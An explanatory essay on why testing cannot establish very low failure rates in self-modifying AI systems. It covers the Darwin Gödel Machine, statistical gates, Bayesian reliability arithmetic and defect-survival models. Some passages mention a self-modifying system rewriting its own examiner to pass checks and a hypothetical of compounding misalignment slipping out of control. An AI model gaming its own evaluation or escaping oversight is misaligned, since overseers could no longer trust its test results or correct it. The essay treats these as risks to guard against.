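# Limits of empirical testing for rare failures in self-modified AI systems

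## What can testing show about an AI system that has changed itself?

A self-modifying AI system changes some part of what makes it work. It may rewrite its program code, its prompts (the written instructions that steer it) or the tools it can call. It may also change its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model turns an input into an output. After each change, a person or an automatic rule has to determine whether the new version is safe to run. The usual method is to test the new version on a batch of tasks and keep it if the results are good enough.

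Testing works well for frequent failures. If a new version of the system fails one task in five, a few dozen tasks will almost certainly reveal the problem. Some failures, though, are so rare that no practical number of tests is likely to produce one.

A *defect* is a flaw that makes the system behave wrongly on some inputs, and a *failure* is one occasion when it does. A defect can remain in a system for years without causing a failure if nobody sends an input that triggers it. A *demand* is a single use of the system, which may be one question, one task, or an entire run of an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps). The *failure rate*, written p, is the probability that a demand drawn from a stated distribution ends in failure. That distribution is usually the *usage distribution*, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in real use.

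### Systems that rewrite themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after formally proving that the rewrite will serve its goals better than carrying on as before. Such a proof would leave little to test, but proofs of this kind are very hard to get for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, call them impossible in practice. They give the example of a tool for running tests, which looks like an obvious gain for a coding agent but, if built for one setup, may confuse the agent when it works on another.

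They therefore replaced the proof with test results. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, a fixed outer program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent is tested on 10 coding tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it is tested on 50 more, and the strongest agents are tested on a further 140. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks from open-source Python projects, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The model's weights stayed frozen, so the gains came from better tools and procedures, such as replacing one string in a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and using a model to choose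 among them.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools in the middle of a job, so the version that finishes a task may differ from the one that started it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to systems such as Hyperagents, where even the procedure for making modifications can be modified. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) counts ordinary automated machine learning, in which software searches over model types and settings, as a constrained form of self-modification.

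Weights change too, but so far people have been involved. In the September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out to measure how much of its AI research is done by AI. Claude "leads" 26% of that work and does none of it fully autonomously, according to Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, and Claude models rated how automated each kind of task was, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A model's rating of its own share of the work is an imperfect measure, but rating error alone would not easily explain the rise from under 1% in February.

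For the parts that these arrangements have in common, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, supply useful names. The *incumbent* is the version now running, the *candidate* is the modified version that may replace it, and the *gate* is the rule that accepts or rejects the candidate. They require the candidate to stay frozen while the decisive tests run. They also put the gate and its test data out of the candidate's reach, since a system that can rewrite its own examiner can pass anything. And they are strict about what exactly has passed. A test of one trained model is evidence about that model, and not about the next model that the same training procedure will produce. (Their own gate is a statistical one, and whether such gates stay reliable over a long series of modifications is a separate problem.)

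Even a well-placed gate depends on the quality of its tests. For example, on a second benchmark, Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that had guided the search but 30.7% on the full set, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. An agent's score on the tasks used to select it tends to overstate its ability. These scores measure average coding ability, which is far easier to estimate than the rate of a failure that occurs once in a million demands.

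### Dijkstra's argument

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic statement of what tests can establish in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He drew this conclusion from a worked example, though people often repeat it as a quip.

A university computer had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing every possible multiplication would show whether the circuit was correct, but there are 2^54 of them, or about 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds each, the test would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would therefore perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

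"This system never fails" is a claim about every possible input. One failure refutes it, but each passed test rules out failure on only one input, so testing can establish the claim only if it covers every input. Dijkstra saw one alternative to testing every input, which was to stop treating the circuit as a black box. A *black-box test* checks only inputs and outputs, but someone who also knows how the multiplier works inside can reason about all the multiplications at once. Dijkstra's Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), went on to argue that programmers should build the program and the proof of its correctness together, and should restrict themselves to programs simple enough to allow it.

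For a language model the list of inputs is incomparably longer. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of exactly 20 tokens, roughly one short sentence. The number of different prompts is

50,000^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93.

At a billion billion prompts per second, testing every possible 20-token prompt would take about 3 × 10^68 years. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish that no user will ever type, but even if only 10 tokens were plausible at each position, 10^20 prompts would remain. Testing those at a million per second would take about three million years. Real prompts also run to thousands of tokens, and an agent's input includes every file and web page it opens. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a good answer once may produce a bad one the next time.

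### Functions that a few tests can pin down

Dijkstra's claim that testing can never show the absence of bugs is a little too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives one exception, a function with so few possible inputs that a tester can try them all. Another exception covers functions with enormous numbers of inputs, provided the tester knows something about their structure.

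Take functions that read a string of n bits and return one bit. Such a function f is linear if

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

for all x and y, where addition works bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. As the lecture notes of Moshkovitz (2016), in *Linearity Testing*, show, this amounts to saying that f adds up a fixed selection of the input bits. The n choices of which bits to include therefore settle all 2^n outputs. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld turned this into a test. Pick x and y at random, run the program on x, on y and on x + y, and check whether the equation holds. A linear function always passes. If the program differs from every linear function on at least a fraction δ of inputs, each round catches it with probability at least δ. A program that survives many rounds is therefore very probably close to some linear function, and the number of rounds this takes depends on δ and not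 on n. (Further checks are necessary to confirm that it is the *right* linear function.)

So far, this is only a modest improvement on checking random outputs against an answer key, because it removes the need for the key. The larger benefit is that a program that passes can then be repaired, as Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. To find f(x), one picks a random r, runs the program on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second result from the first. By linearity, the difference is f(x) if both results are correct. Each of the two inputs is random when taken by itself, so if the program errs on 1% of inputs, the difference is wrong at most 2% of the time. A majority vote over enough choices of r makes the error rate as low as desired.

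If a program is wrong on exactly one input out of 2^100, no feasible amount of random testing will find that input. The repaired program still gets it right, because it computes the answer from the original program's outputs on other inputs. The same method works for low-degree polynomials, since their values at evenly spaced points also satisfy a fixed equation.

For a learned model, no known equation relates the right answer for one prompt to the right answers for others. Rewording a question generally should not change the answer, but loose regularities like this have many exceptions (inserting the word "not" should flip the answer) and fall far short of determining the whole function. Training fits the weights to examples and doesn't impose such an equation on the result, so nobody can work out a model's proper response to one dangerous request from its responses to a thousand harmless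 ones. Often there is also no formula for what counts as correct, and a *grader* (a person, program or model) has to decide whether a tested output is a failure. Dijkstra's advice to grow program and proof together has no obvious application to weights that nobody wrote, but it still applies to the ordinary code around the model, which is one reason evidence other than testing has a role.

### Three different claims

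Suppose a candidate has no failures in 10,000 tests. Its developers might make any of three claims, which are easy to confuse in conversation.

The weakest claim that clean tests can support is that nobody saw a failure. This claim is only about the past, and it is true if the grader graded correctly. A stronger claim is that the failure rate on future demands is below some number p. This prediction holds only for the distribution the tests came from, requires tests chosen at random from that distribution, and always has some chance of being wrong. We can calculate how small a p a given number of clean tests supports. The strongest claim is that failure is impossible, which requires exhaustive testing or an argument from the system's structure. Passing a sample of tests, even 10,000 of them, is the wrong kind of evidence for this claim.

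A flawless system is certain to pass all 10,000 tests, while a system that fails once in a million demands has a 99% chance of passing them all. Passing every test therefore gives hardly any reason to believe that a system is flawless rather than one that fails once in a million demands.

The safety discussion in *Darwin Gödel Machine* makes the weakest of these claims, and the claim is justified. Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents' performance and code changes and report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. They don't estimate a failure rate from this, and they couldn't have, because their benchmarks measured only coding. They also warn that changes selected purely for benchmark scores might introduce vulnerabilities that the benchmarks miss.

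### Why rare failures matter

A failure rate of one in a million would matter little for a system that handled only a few thousand harmless requests, but AI agents handle far more. Reuters reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and that they made more than a billion decisions over the month. One failure per million decisions would mean more than a thousand failures that month. Anthropic's screening blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 in all. A filter can stop harmless actions and miss harmful ones, so blocked actions are not a count of failures, but they give an idea of how often rare events happen at this volume.

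Small failure rates also compound over long tasks. Dijkstra observed that a program works only if all its components do, so if each of N components works with probability p, the program works with probability p^N. The same calculation applies to an agent that works through many steps. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability 0.999, independently of the others, and the task tolerates no mistakes, the agent completes the task only about 37% of the time.

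Some failures cannot be undone. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits destroyed an agent's ability to edit code, so it could not repair the damage. The experiment could continue because it discarded the broken agents and kept an archive of working ones. But restoring an old version doesn't always help. Wu and colleagues note that it does not recover resources already spent, and it cannot undo the leak of a password either. In a self-modifying system, a flaw may also shape later versions. The Decoder quotes an Anthropic report on the possibility that rare cases of misalignment, where a model pursues something other than what its developers intended, could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". This scenario is hypothetical, but it is the one in which wrongly accepting a single modification would do the most harm.

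If even one failure is unacceptable, the tolerable failure rate depends on how many demands the system will meet. Over a billion independent demands, a failure rate of one in a billion still gives a 63% chance of at least one failure.

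## How many failure-free tests does a very low failure rate require?

Take a candidate with failure rate p, and a tester who draws n demands at random from the usage distribution, each independently of the rest. The candidate handles any one of them correctly with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

This is the chance that a system that bad gets through with a clean record. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of p or worse needs it to be small, say no more than α. Setting e^(−pn) ≤ α and solving for n gives

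n ≥ ln(1/α) / p.

For the customary α of 5%, ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so it takes about 3/p failure-free tests to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. At 99% confidence, it takes about 4.6/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed (95%) | Clean tests needed (99%) | Time for the 95% figure at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2 days |
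| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 57 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 570 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 5,700 years |

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the same figures as the top of this table, 4,600 and 46,000, for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It reports that engineers ran a test of the larger size on the protection system of Sizewell B, a British power station.

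Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that "95% confidence" means a system with a failure rate worse than p had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the system is good enough. Suppose 90 of 100 candidate systems fail at exactly the rate p and the other 10 never fail. After 3/p tests each, all 10 flawless systems will have passed, along with an average of 4.5 of the bad ones. Nearly a third of the systems that passed are therefore bad, even though each passed a test with 95% confidence.

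The formula does not include the number of possible inputs, so three thousand tests drawn at random from the usage distribution support the same claim about a thermostat as about a language model with about 10^93 possible short prompts. The number of inputs, which made exhaustive testing hopeless for Dijkstra's multiplier, is therefore no longer an obstacle. However, the tests bound the share of uses that fail, not the number of inputs that fail. If all the prompts were equally likely, a failure rate of one in a thousand would allow for about 10^90 prompts that produce a failure.

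### More testing than use

Over the M demands that a system meets after its release, the chance of at least one failure is at most Mp, and very close to Mp when that product is small. To keep the chance below ε, the developer needs p to be no more than about ε/M. Putting this into the 3/p rule gives the number of clean tests:

n ≈ 3M/ε.

Since ε is less than 1, n is always larger than M. The tester has to run 3/ε times as many demands as the system will ever serve, regardless of the size of the deployment.

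To keep the chance of any failure in a billion demands to 1%, p has to be one in 100 billion, which requires 300 billion failure-free tests. Anthropic's internal agents make about a billion decisions a month, and at that rate the tests would take 25 years. Even a developer who would accept a 50% chance of at least one failure during deployment needs about 4.3 failure-free tests for every demand the system will serve.

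Aviation ran into this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less excessive than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure from a single system, and each aircraft has many systems. That 10% implies that the fleet flies roughly 100 million hours in total. Showing by tests alone that the software meets the requirement would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or 30 times the fleet's total flying time.

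### Copies and speed

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. The expected wait is 11,400 years with 100 copies running in parallel, and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli add that a single failure is too little data for a satisfactory estimate, and that the equipment is usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

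They also found an exception. They kept the same target for a ten-hour mission, assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second, and varied how often the system receives an input in real use.

| Inputs in real use | Expected testing time before one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
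| 1 a month | 16 days |

A system that receives fewer inputs can tolerate a higher failure rate per input, and a higher rate takes fewer tests to check. At one input a day, the tolerable rate is about one in 420 million, and 420 million tests at a tenth of a second each take 1.32 years. That is the average wait for a first failure at that rate. A 95% bound takes three times as long, or about four years. Butler and Finelli did not expect many real systems to benefit. Systems that receive few inputs usually spend longer on each one, and checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

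AI models are much easier to copy than flight computers. A copy of the weights is exact, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If each test is a short question that takes a second, 10,000 copies can get through 300 billion tests in about a year, but the same number of tests would take 3,400 years if each were an agent run lasting an hour. Faster chips can shorten some of that hour, but an agent also waits for programs to compile, websites to load and people to reply.

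Models are quick to test, so they satisfy half of the exception. They mostly don't satisfy the other half, because a developer who can run 10,000 copies for testing can also run 10,000 copies for customers. If a test uses about as much computing as a real demand, a 1% target requires 300 times as much computing for testing as for the whole deployment. Faster hardware speeds up both testing and deployment, so it doesn't change the ratio.

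The exception does apply to a model with a narrow job that seldom comes up. Reactor protection software, for example, acts only when the plant strays outside safe conditions. The gate in a self-modifying system might be another example. If a model only judges proposed modifications, and will judge 1,000 of them in its lifetime, then 300,000 failure-free tests are enough to hold the chance of any failure to 1%. A well-funded developer could run that many tests if it had 300,000 realistic modifications whose correct verdicts it already knew.

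### What a clean record predicts

The 3M/ε calculation is indirect because it first finds the highest failure rate that the tests do not rule out, then works out what would happen if the system failed at that rate. A more direct approach is to calculate the probability that the system will handle the next M demands without failure, given that it did so for the last n.

Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a spread of probability over the possible failure rates, and then shifts the probability towards the rates that made the observed results more likely. For an assessor who starts out ignorant, they use a prior that treats all failure rates alike. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of a further time t without failure comes out as

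t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Littlewood and Strigini apply this to aviation. An assessor who has only the test record needs a billion failure-free hours of testing to have even odds that the system will run for another billion without failing.

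If we count demands instead of hours, the probability that a deployment of M demands will be failure-free after n clean tests is about n/(n + M). For this to reach 99%, n must be 99 times M, so a billion-demand deployment needs 99 billion clean tests instead of 300 billion. This is about a third as many because the calculation averages over the failure rates that remain plausible instead of assuming the worst of them. The tests must still outnumber the demands in the deployment.

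Nobody is this ignorant about a system they have built, and Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that the prior is unrealistic. They then ask how much an assessor must already believe for a short test to be enough. In their example, the system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts a thousand. One prior that meets the requirement after the test already gave a probability of 0.458 before it, and the thousand failure-free hours raised that to 0.5. With other priors that meet the requirement, the test raises the probability even less. Nearly all of the assessor's confidence comes from beliefs held before the test, and is only as reliable as the basis for those beliefs.

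### Starting from beliefs one can defend

An assessor usually has some grounds for confidence in a system before testing it, but rarely enough to justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

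Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the simplest version. Before testing, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no worse than a strict goal g. The claim to establish is a looser bound b. In the worst case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that misses it has a failure rate just above b, where the tests have the most trouble exposing it. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence in b is then at least

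θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

If the goal g is one in 100,000 and the bound b is one in 10,000, an assessor who starts 75% confident in the goal needs about 20,500 clean tests to reach 95% confidence in the bound. One who starts only 10% confident needs about 57,000. The 3/p rule, which uses no prior, requires 30,000. Quite different starting opinions therefore change the required number of tests by only a factor of about two in either direction.

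A prior that looks harmless can greatly reduce the number of failure-free tests required. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many are needed to conclude that software has about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it takes 4,602. They then keep only how much probability the uniform prior puts below one in a million, between one in a million and a second threshold, and above that threshold. With nothing else assumed, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the second threshold. The uniform prior requires fewer tests because it puts 90% of its probability on failure rates above 10%, which a few dozen clean tests effectively rule out. The most conservative prior that fits those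 three amounts moves this probability to rates low enough that the software could still pass the tests, but high enough to make a failure in the next 46 demands more likely.

A real chance that the system is flawless helps more. Suppose an assessor can defend a 90% probability that the system has no defects, but assumes nothing about the remaining 10%. With as many clean tests as the deployment has demands, the same worst-case reasoning gives at least a 97% chance of a deployment without failure, compared with 50% for the ignorant assessor. Reaching 99% takes about three and a half times as many tests as demands, rather than 99 times as many. But it's hard to see how anyone could defend the 90% for a large learned model. Salako and Zhao rule out even the possibility of fault-free software for self-driving cars because it depends on imperfect machine learning, as language models also do.

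### Tests that resemble one another

The calculations so far assume independent tests, which AI developers often can't run. For example, a benchmark might contain 3 million questions made by rewording 3,000 originals. If a model that gets one wording right nearly always gets the others right, the benchmark provides closer to 3,000 independent tests than 3 million. Thousands of agent runs in one simulated office have the same weakness.

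To measure the damage, Salako and Zhao use a model in which each result depends on the one before. Let λ be the probability that a failure is followed at once by another failure. When the tests are independent, λ is simply p. When failures cluster, λ is larger, and for a given overall failure rate the clusters must then be further apart. After a success, the next test fails with probability of only about p(1 − λ), so the number of clean tests needed grows to roughly

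3 / [p(1 − λ)].

If λ is 0.9, the tester needs ten times as many failure-free tests. If λ is 1, every later test has the same result as the first. Salako and Zhao note that a system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

An assessor generally doesn't know λ, and Salako and Zhao's analysis allows for that uncertainty. In one of their examples, the assessor gives only a 5% probability to results clustering. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the system rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. The fall is counterintuitive but logically sound. Even a good system, one that fails once in 100,000 demands, has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests. If the tests were all alike, a much worse system would pass them almost every time. At some point, a problem with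 the tests becomes the better explanation for a failure-free record. Salako and Zhao mention that the tests may be unrepresentatively easy or that failures may be going unnoticed.

The fall does not happen if the assessor gives some probability to the system being flawless, since a flawless system would explain any number of failure-free tests. An assessor who gives that no probability will eventually learn more from checking the tests than from running another million of them.

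### Failures that the grader misses

If a grader catches only a share s of the failures that occur in testing, a failure both happens and comes to light with probability ps. The tester needs

n ≈ 3 / (ps)

clean tests. A grader that misses half of the failures doubles the work, and one that catches a tenth of them multiplies it by ten. If there is a type of failure that the grader never recognises, such as a subtle security hole in otherwise good code, s is zero for that type and no number of tests says anything about it.

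The tester can check the grader by giving it outputs that are known to be failures, and the 3/p rule applies here too. If the grader catches all 30 planted failures, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about one in ten. A miss rate of one in ten would add only 11% to the number of tests. But the bound holds only if the planted failures are like the ones that matter. A failure that nobody has seen yet is hard to plant, and invented examples are probably easier to spot than real ones.

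Graders also raise false alarms. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million tests, and a grader that wrongly flags one good output in a thousand will flag about 3,000 of them. Someone has to review every flag, and may dismiss a real failure as a false alarm. At these rates a run with no alarms almost never happens, so a failure-free result depends on the reviewer's judgement that every alarm was false.

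Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their argument after 20 years. They thought the main difficulty had shifted toward whether the test equipment and the grader could be trusted, because computers had become fast and cheap enough to make very long simulated tests feasible. They also objected to a common reading of their work, that testing can never support a claim beyond one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such limit, and how far testing can go depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required.

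### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best example of a learned system with enough use to test a low failure rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far these cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as one demand, the 3/p rule requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bound it, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars to be safe by test-driving them before release.

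Ten years later, Google's project has become the robotaxi company Waymo. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million fully autonomous miles through the end of March, and the company reported over 270 million through the end of June. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) also puts the growth at 50 million miles a quarter, so the total by early December is probably around 350 million. That is well above Kalra and Paddock's figure, but theirs assumes no deaths, while Waymo's total counts all miles driven. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to nearly 580 million. The software also changed over those years, which leaves open how far miles driven by an old version count towards a new one.

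More common failures are far easier to measure. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Over the same distance, human drivers would cause about half a death on average. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 58% chance of recording no deaths, so a record of zero deaths would have been almost no evidence that Waymo's cars were less deadly.

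Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's mileage. A December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that nobody builds such a vehicle without first taking many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The objection is fair, and conservative Bayesian inference is one way to take the precautions into account. But much of the support for the claimed failure rate must then come from the precautions, as it came from the prior in Littlewood and Strigini's example.

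Matching human drivers is also a low standard. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and a fleet that replaced them all and was exactly as safe would still kill about 33,000 people annually. For a 99% chance of no deaths in one year of that driving, the 3M/ε rule would require 900 trillion test miles without a death, which would take Waymo 4.5 million years at 50 million miles a quarter.

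## Why do some defects survive long testing?

So far we have treated the failure rate p as a single number, but a system usually has several defects, and some cause failures far more often than others. One might cause a failure on average once in a hundred demands, and another once in a hundred million. If no two defects ever cause the same failure, p is the sum of their individual rates. A tester who fixes each defect when it first causes a failure will tend to remove the frequent ones early, so the defects left after long testing are mostly those that rarely cause failures.

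### Once in 5,000 years

The best-known evidence is a 1984 analysis by Edward Adams of IBM, which covered design errors that customers had reported in the company's software between 1975 and 1980. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the defects each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of execution. Customers found them because IBM's programs ran on many machines at once. With 5,000 copies running, such a defect causes an error about once a year. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing it before release would need about 15,000 machine-years of testing.

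Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, concludes from the same data that testing can find only the defects behind two-thirds of a system's failures. This is probably too pessimistic, because if a third of the *defects* are this rare, they cause much less than a third of the failures. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe Adams's result as showing that a small proportion of the defects caused most of the failures in use.

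Rare defects still matter when there are many of them. A program with a thousand defects that each cause a failure about once every 5,000 years will fail about once every five years, and fixing any one of them lowers its failure rate by only 0.1%. The fix may also introduce a new defect. Adams took this into account and concluded that, for most defects found late in a program's life, a typical customer would do better to wait until a problem occurs than to install every fix in advance.

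This evidence is old, and there is little of it. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls Adams's data set tiny but one of the few public ones with any measure of use. IBM had that measure because it charged customers by machine usage. Without a measure of use, nobody can tell a rare defect from a defect in a program that hardly anyone runs.

The number of defects testers find is a poor guide to the number they miss. Fenton and Neil describe two releases of a large commercial system in which almost all the defects found before release were in modules that showed almost none in use. One possible explanation is that testers had examined those modules thoroughly and neglected the others, but there was no record of testing effort to confirm it.

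### Diminishing returns

Engineers have long tried to predict how a program will improve as they debug it. A *reliability growth model* is a statistical curve fitted to the times between successive failures, with a repair after each failure. It estimates the current failure rate and extrapolates to later versions. Littlewood and Strigini used such a model to analyse the testing of a military-style command and control system, and some of their results show the pattern of improvement.

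| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time per unit of mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time rose nearly twelvefold, but the mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini report the same pattern consistently in their other work. A NASA paper, *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, reports a more abrupt pattern in most data, with a brief period of frequent failures followed by a long period with a low, constant failure rate.

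Littlewood and Strigini think that growth models can make accurate predictions at modest levels of reliability. No single model works for every program, but engineers can learn which to trust by comparing each model's past predictions with what happened next. At very high levels of reliability, no improvement in the models would help, because a program that rarely fails provides very little data.

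Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment on six programs to work out what this means for their flight software, which is limited to one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. One program, A1, failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. On the fitted curve, the failure rate falls by a factor of about four with each repair. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement allows about 2.8 failures per million billion inputs, and on this curve the programmers would reach that rate after removing 23 defects. The last of the 23 would take about 10^14 tests to appear, or 340,000 years at a tenth of a second per test. For the other five programs, the last defect would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

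Six data points can't support a forecast across eleven orders of magnitude, and Butler and Finelli don't make one. They accept all of the growth model's assumptions, including perfect repairs, and still find that the testing would take absurdly long.

### How the failure rate falls with testing

A short calculation explains why the returns diminish. Take a defect that causes a failure with probability λ on each test. As with the failure rate of a whole system, its chance of getting through t independent tests without showing itself is about

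e^(−λt).

If the tester fixes it at its first failure, the defect's expected contribution to the failure rate after t tests is its rate multiplied by its chance of still being there:

λe^(−λt).

Very frequent defects contribute almost nothing to the failure rate that remains after testing because they have almost certainly been found and removed, while very rare ones almost certainly remain but contribute little because λ is so small. Defects with λ close to 1/t contribute the most, since they are just rare enough to have had a fair chance of escaping detection.

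The total depends on how many defects there are at each rate. Suppose they are spread evenly over the logarithm of λ, so that there are as many between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in a million and one in 10 million. Let k be the number in each e-fold, meaning a range in which the highest rate is e (about 2.718) times the lowest. The number of defects with rates between λ and λ + dλ is then k dλ/λ. Adding up their contributions gives

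∫ λe^(−λt) · (k/λ) dλ = k ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = k/t.

To make the failure rate ten times lower, the tester has to run ten times as many tests in total, even when fixing defects along the way. After t tests, the failure rate is k/t, so the number of defects found grows only with the logarithm of t. Each doubling of t turns up about 0.7k more defects.

Program A1 roughly fits this pattern. Each of its defects is about a quarter as frequent as the one before, so they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with k about 0.7. Littlewood and Strigini's command and control system did worse, with estimates of k that rose from 22 to 70. These estimates come from the last column of their table, which gives the test time divided by the mean time to the next failure. That ratio equals k if the failure rate is k/t. The rise suggests that the system had more defects at low rates than at high ones.

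### A bound for any spread of defects

Real defects need not be spread evenly. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, avoid the question by assuming the worst about every defect. The contribution λe^(−λt) is largest when λ is exactly 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). A program that started with N defects therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

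N/(et)

after t tests, whatever the individual rates are. The calculation assumes that the tests are drawn from the usage distribution, that this distribution stays the same, that no two defects cause the same failure, and that the programmers fix each defect at its first failure without disturbing the others. If a defect has to cause d failures before anyone manages to fix it, the bound becomes d times as high.

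The bound is also an average. A single defect at the worst-case rate has a 63% chance of having been removed and a 37% chance of surviving, in which case the program still fails at the full rate of 1/t.

In a later paper, Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, ask what rates programs really have. A defect deep inside a program causes a failure only if the program takes a particular series of branches to reach it. Its rate is therefore a product of many probabilities, and the logarithm of such a product tends to follow a bell curve. A test on a 10,000-line program written for the European Space Agency, with known defects, was consistent with this. If σ is the width of the bell curve, measured in e-folds, the bound improves to

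N/(√(2π) σt).

This is the k/t law again, where k is the number of defects per e-fold at the peak of the curve. For seven versions of IBM and Stratus systems, σ was between 2.56 and 3.51, so the bound is about two to three times lower than the worst case.

For example, suppose the ordinary code around an AI model has 100,000 lines. Ladkin puts good practice at less than one defect per thousand lines, so take N to be 100. Suppose the goal is a failure rate of one in a million tasks. If every defect is fixed as it appears, reaching that goal takes 37 million tests in the worst case, and up to 13 million with a σ of 3. A goal of one in a billion takes a thousand times as many. Under the 3/p rule, confirming a one-in-a-million rate that the system already has takes only 3 million clean tests. Reaching that rate through testing and repair can take more.

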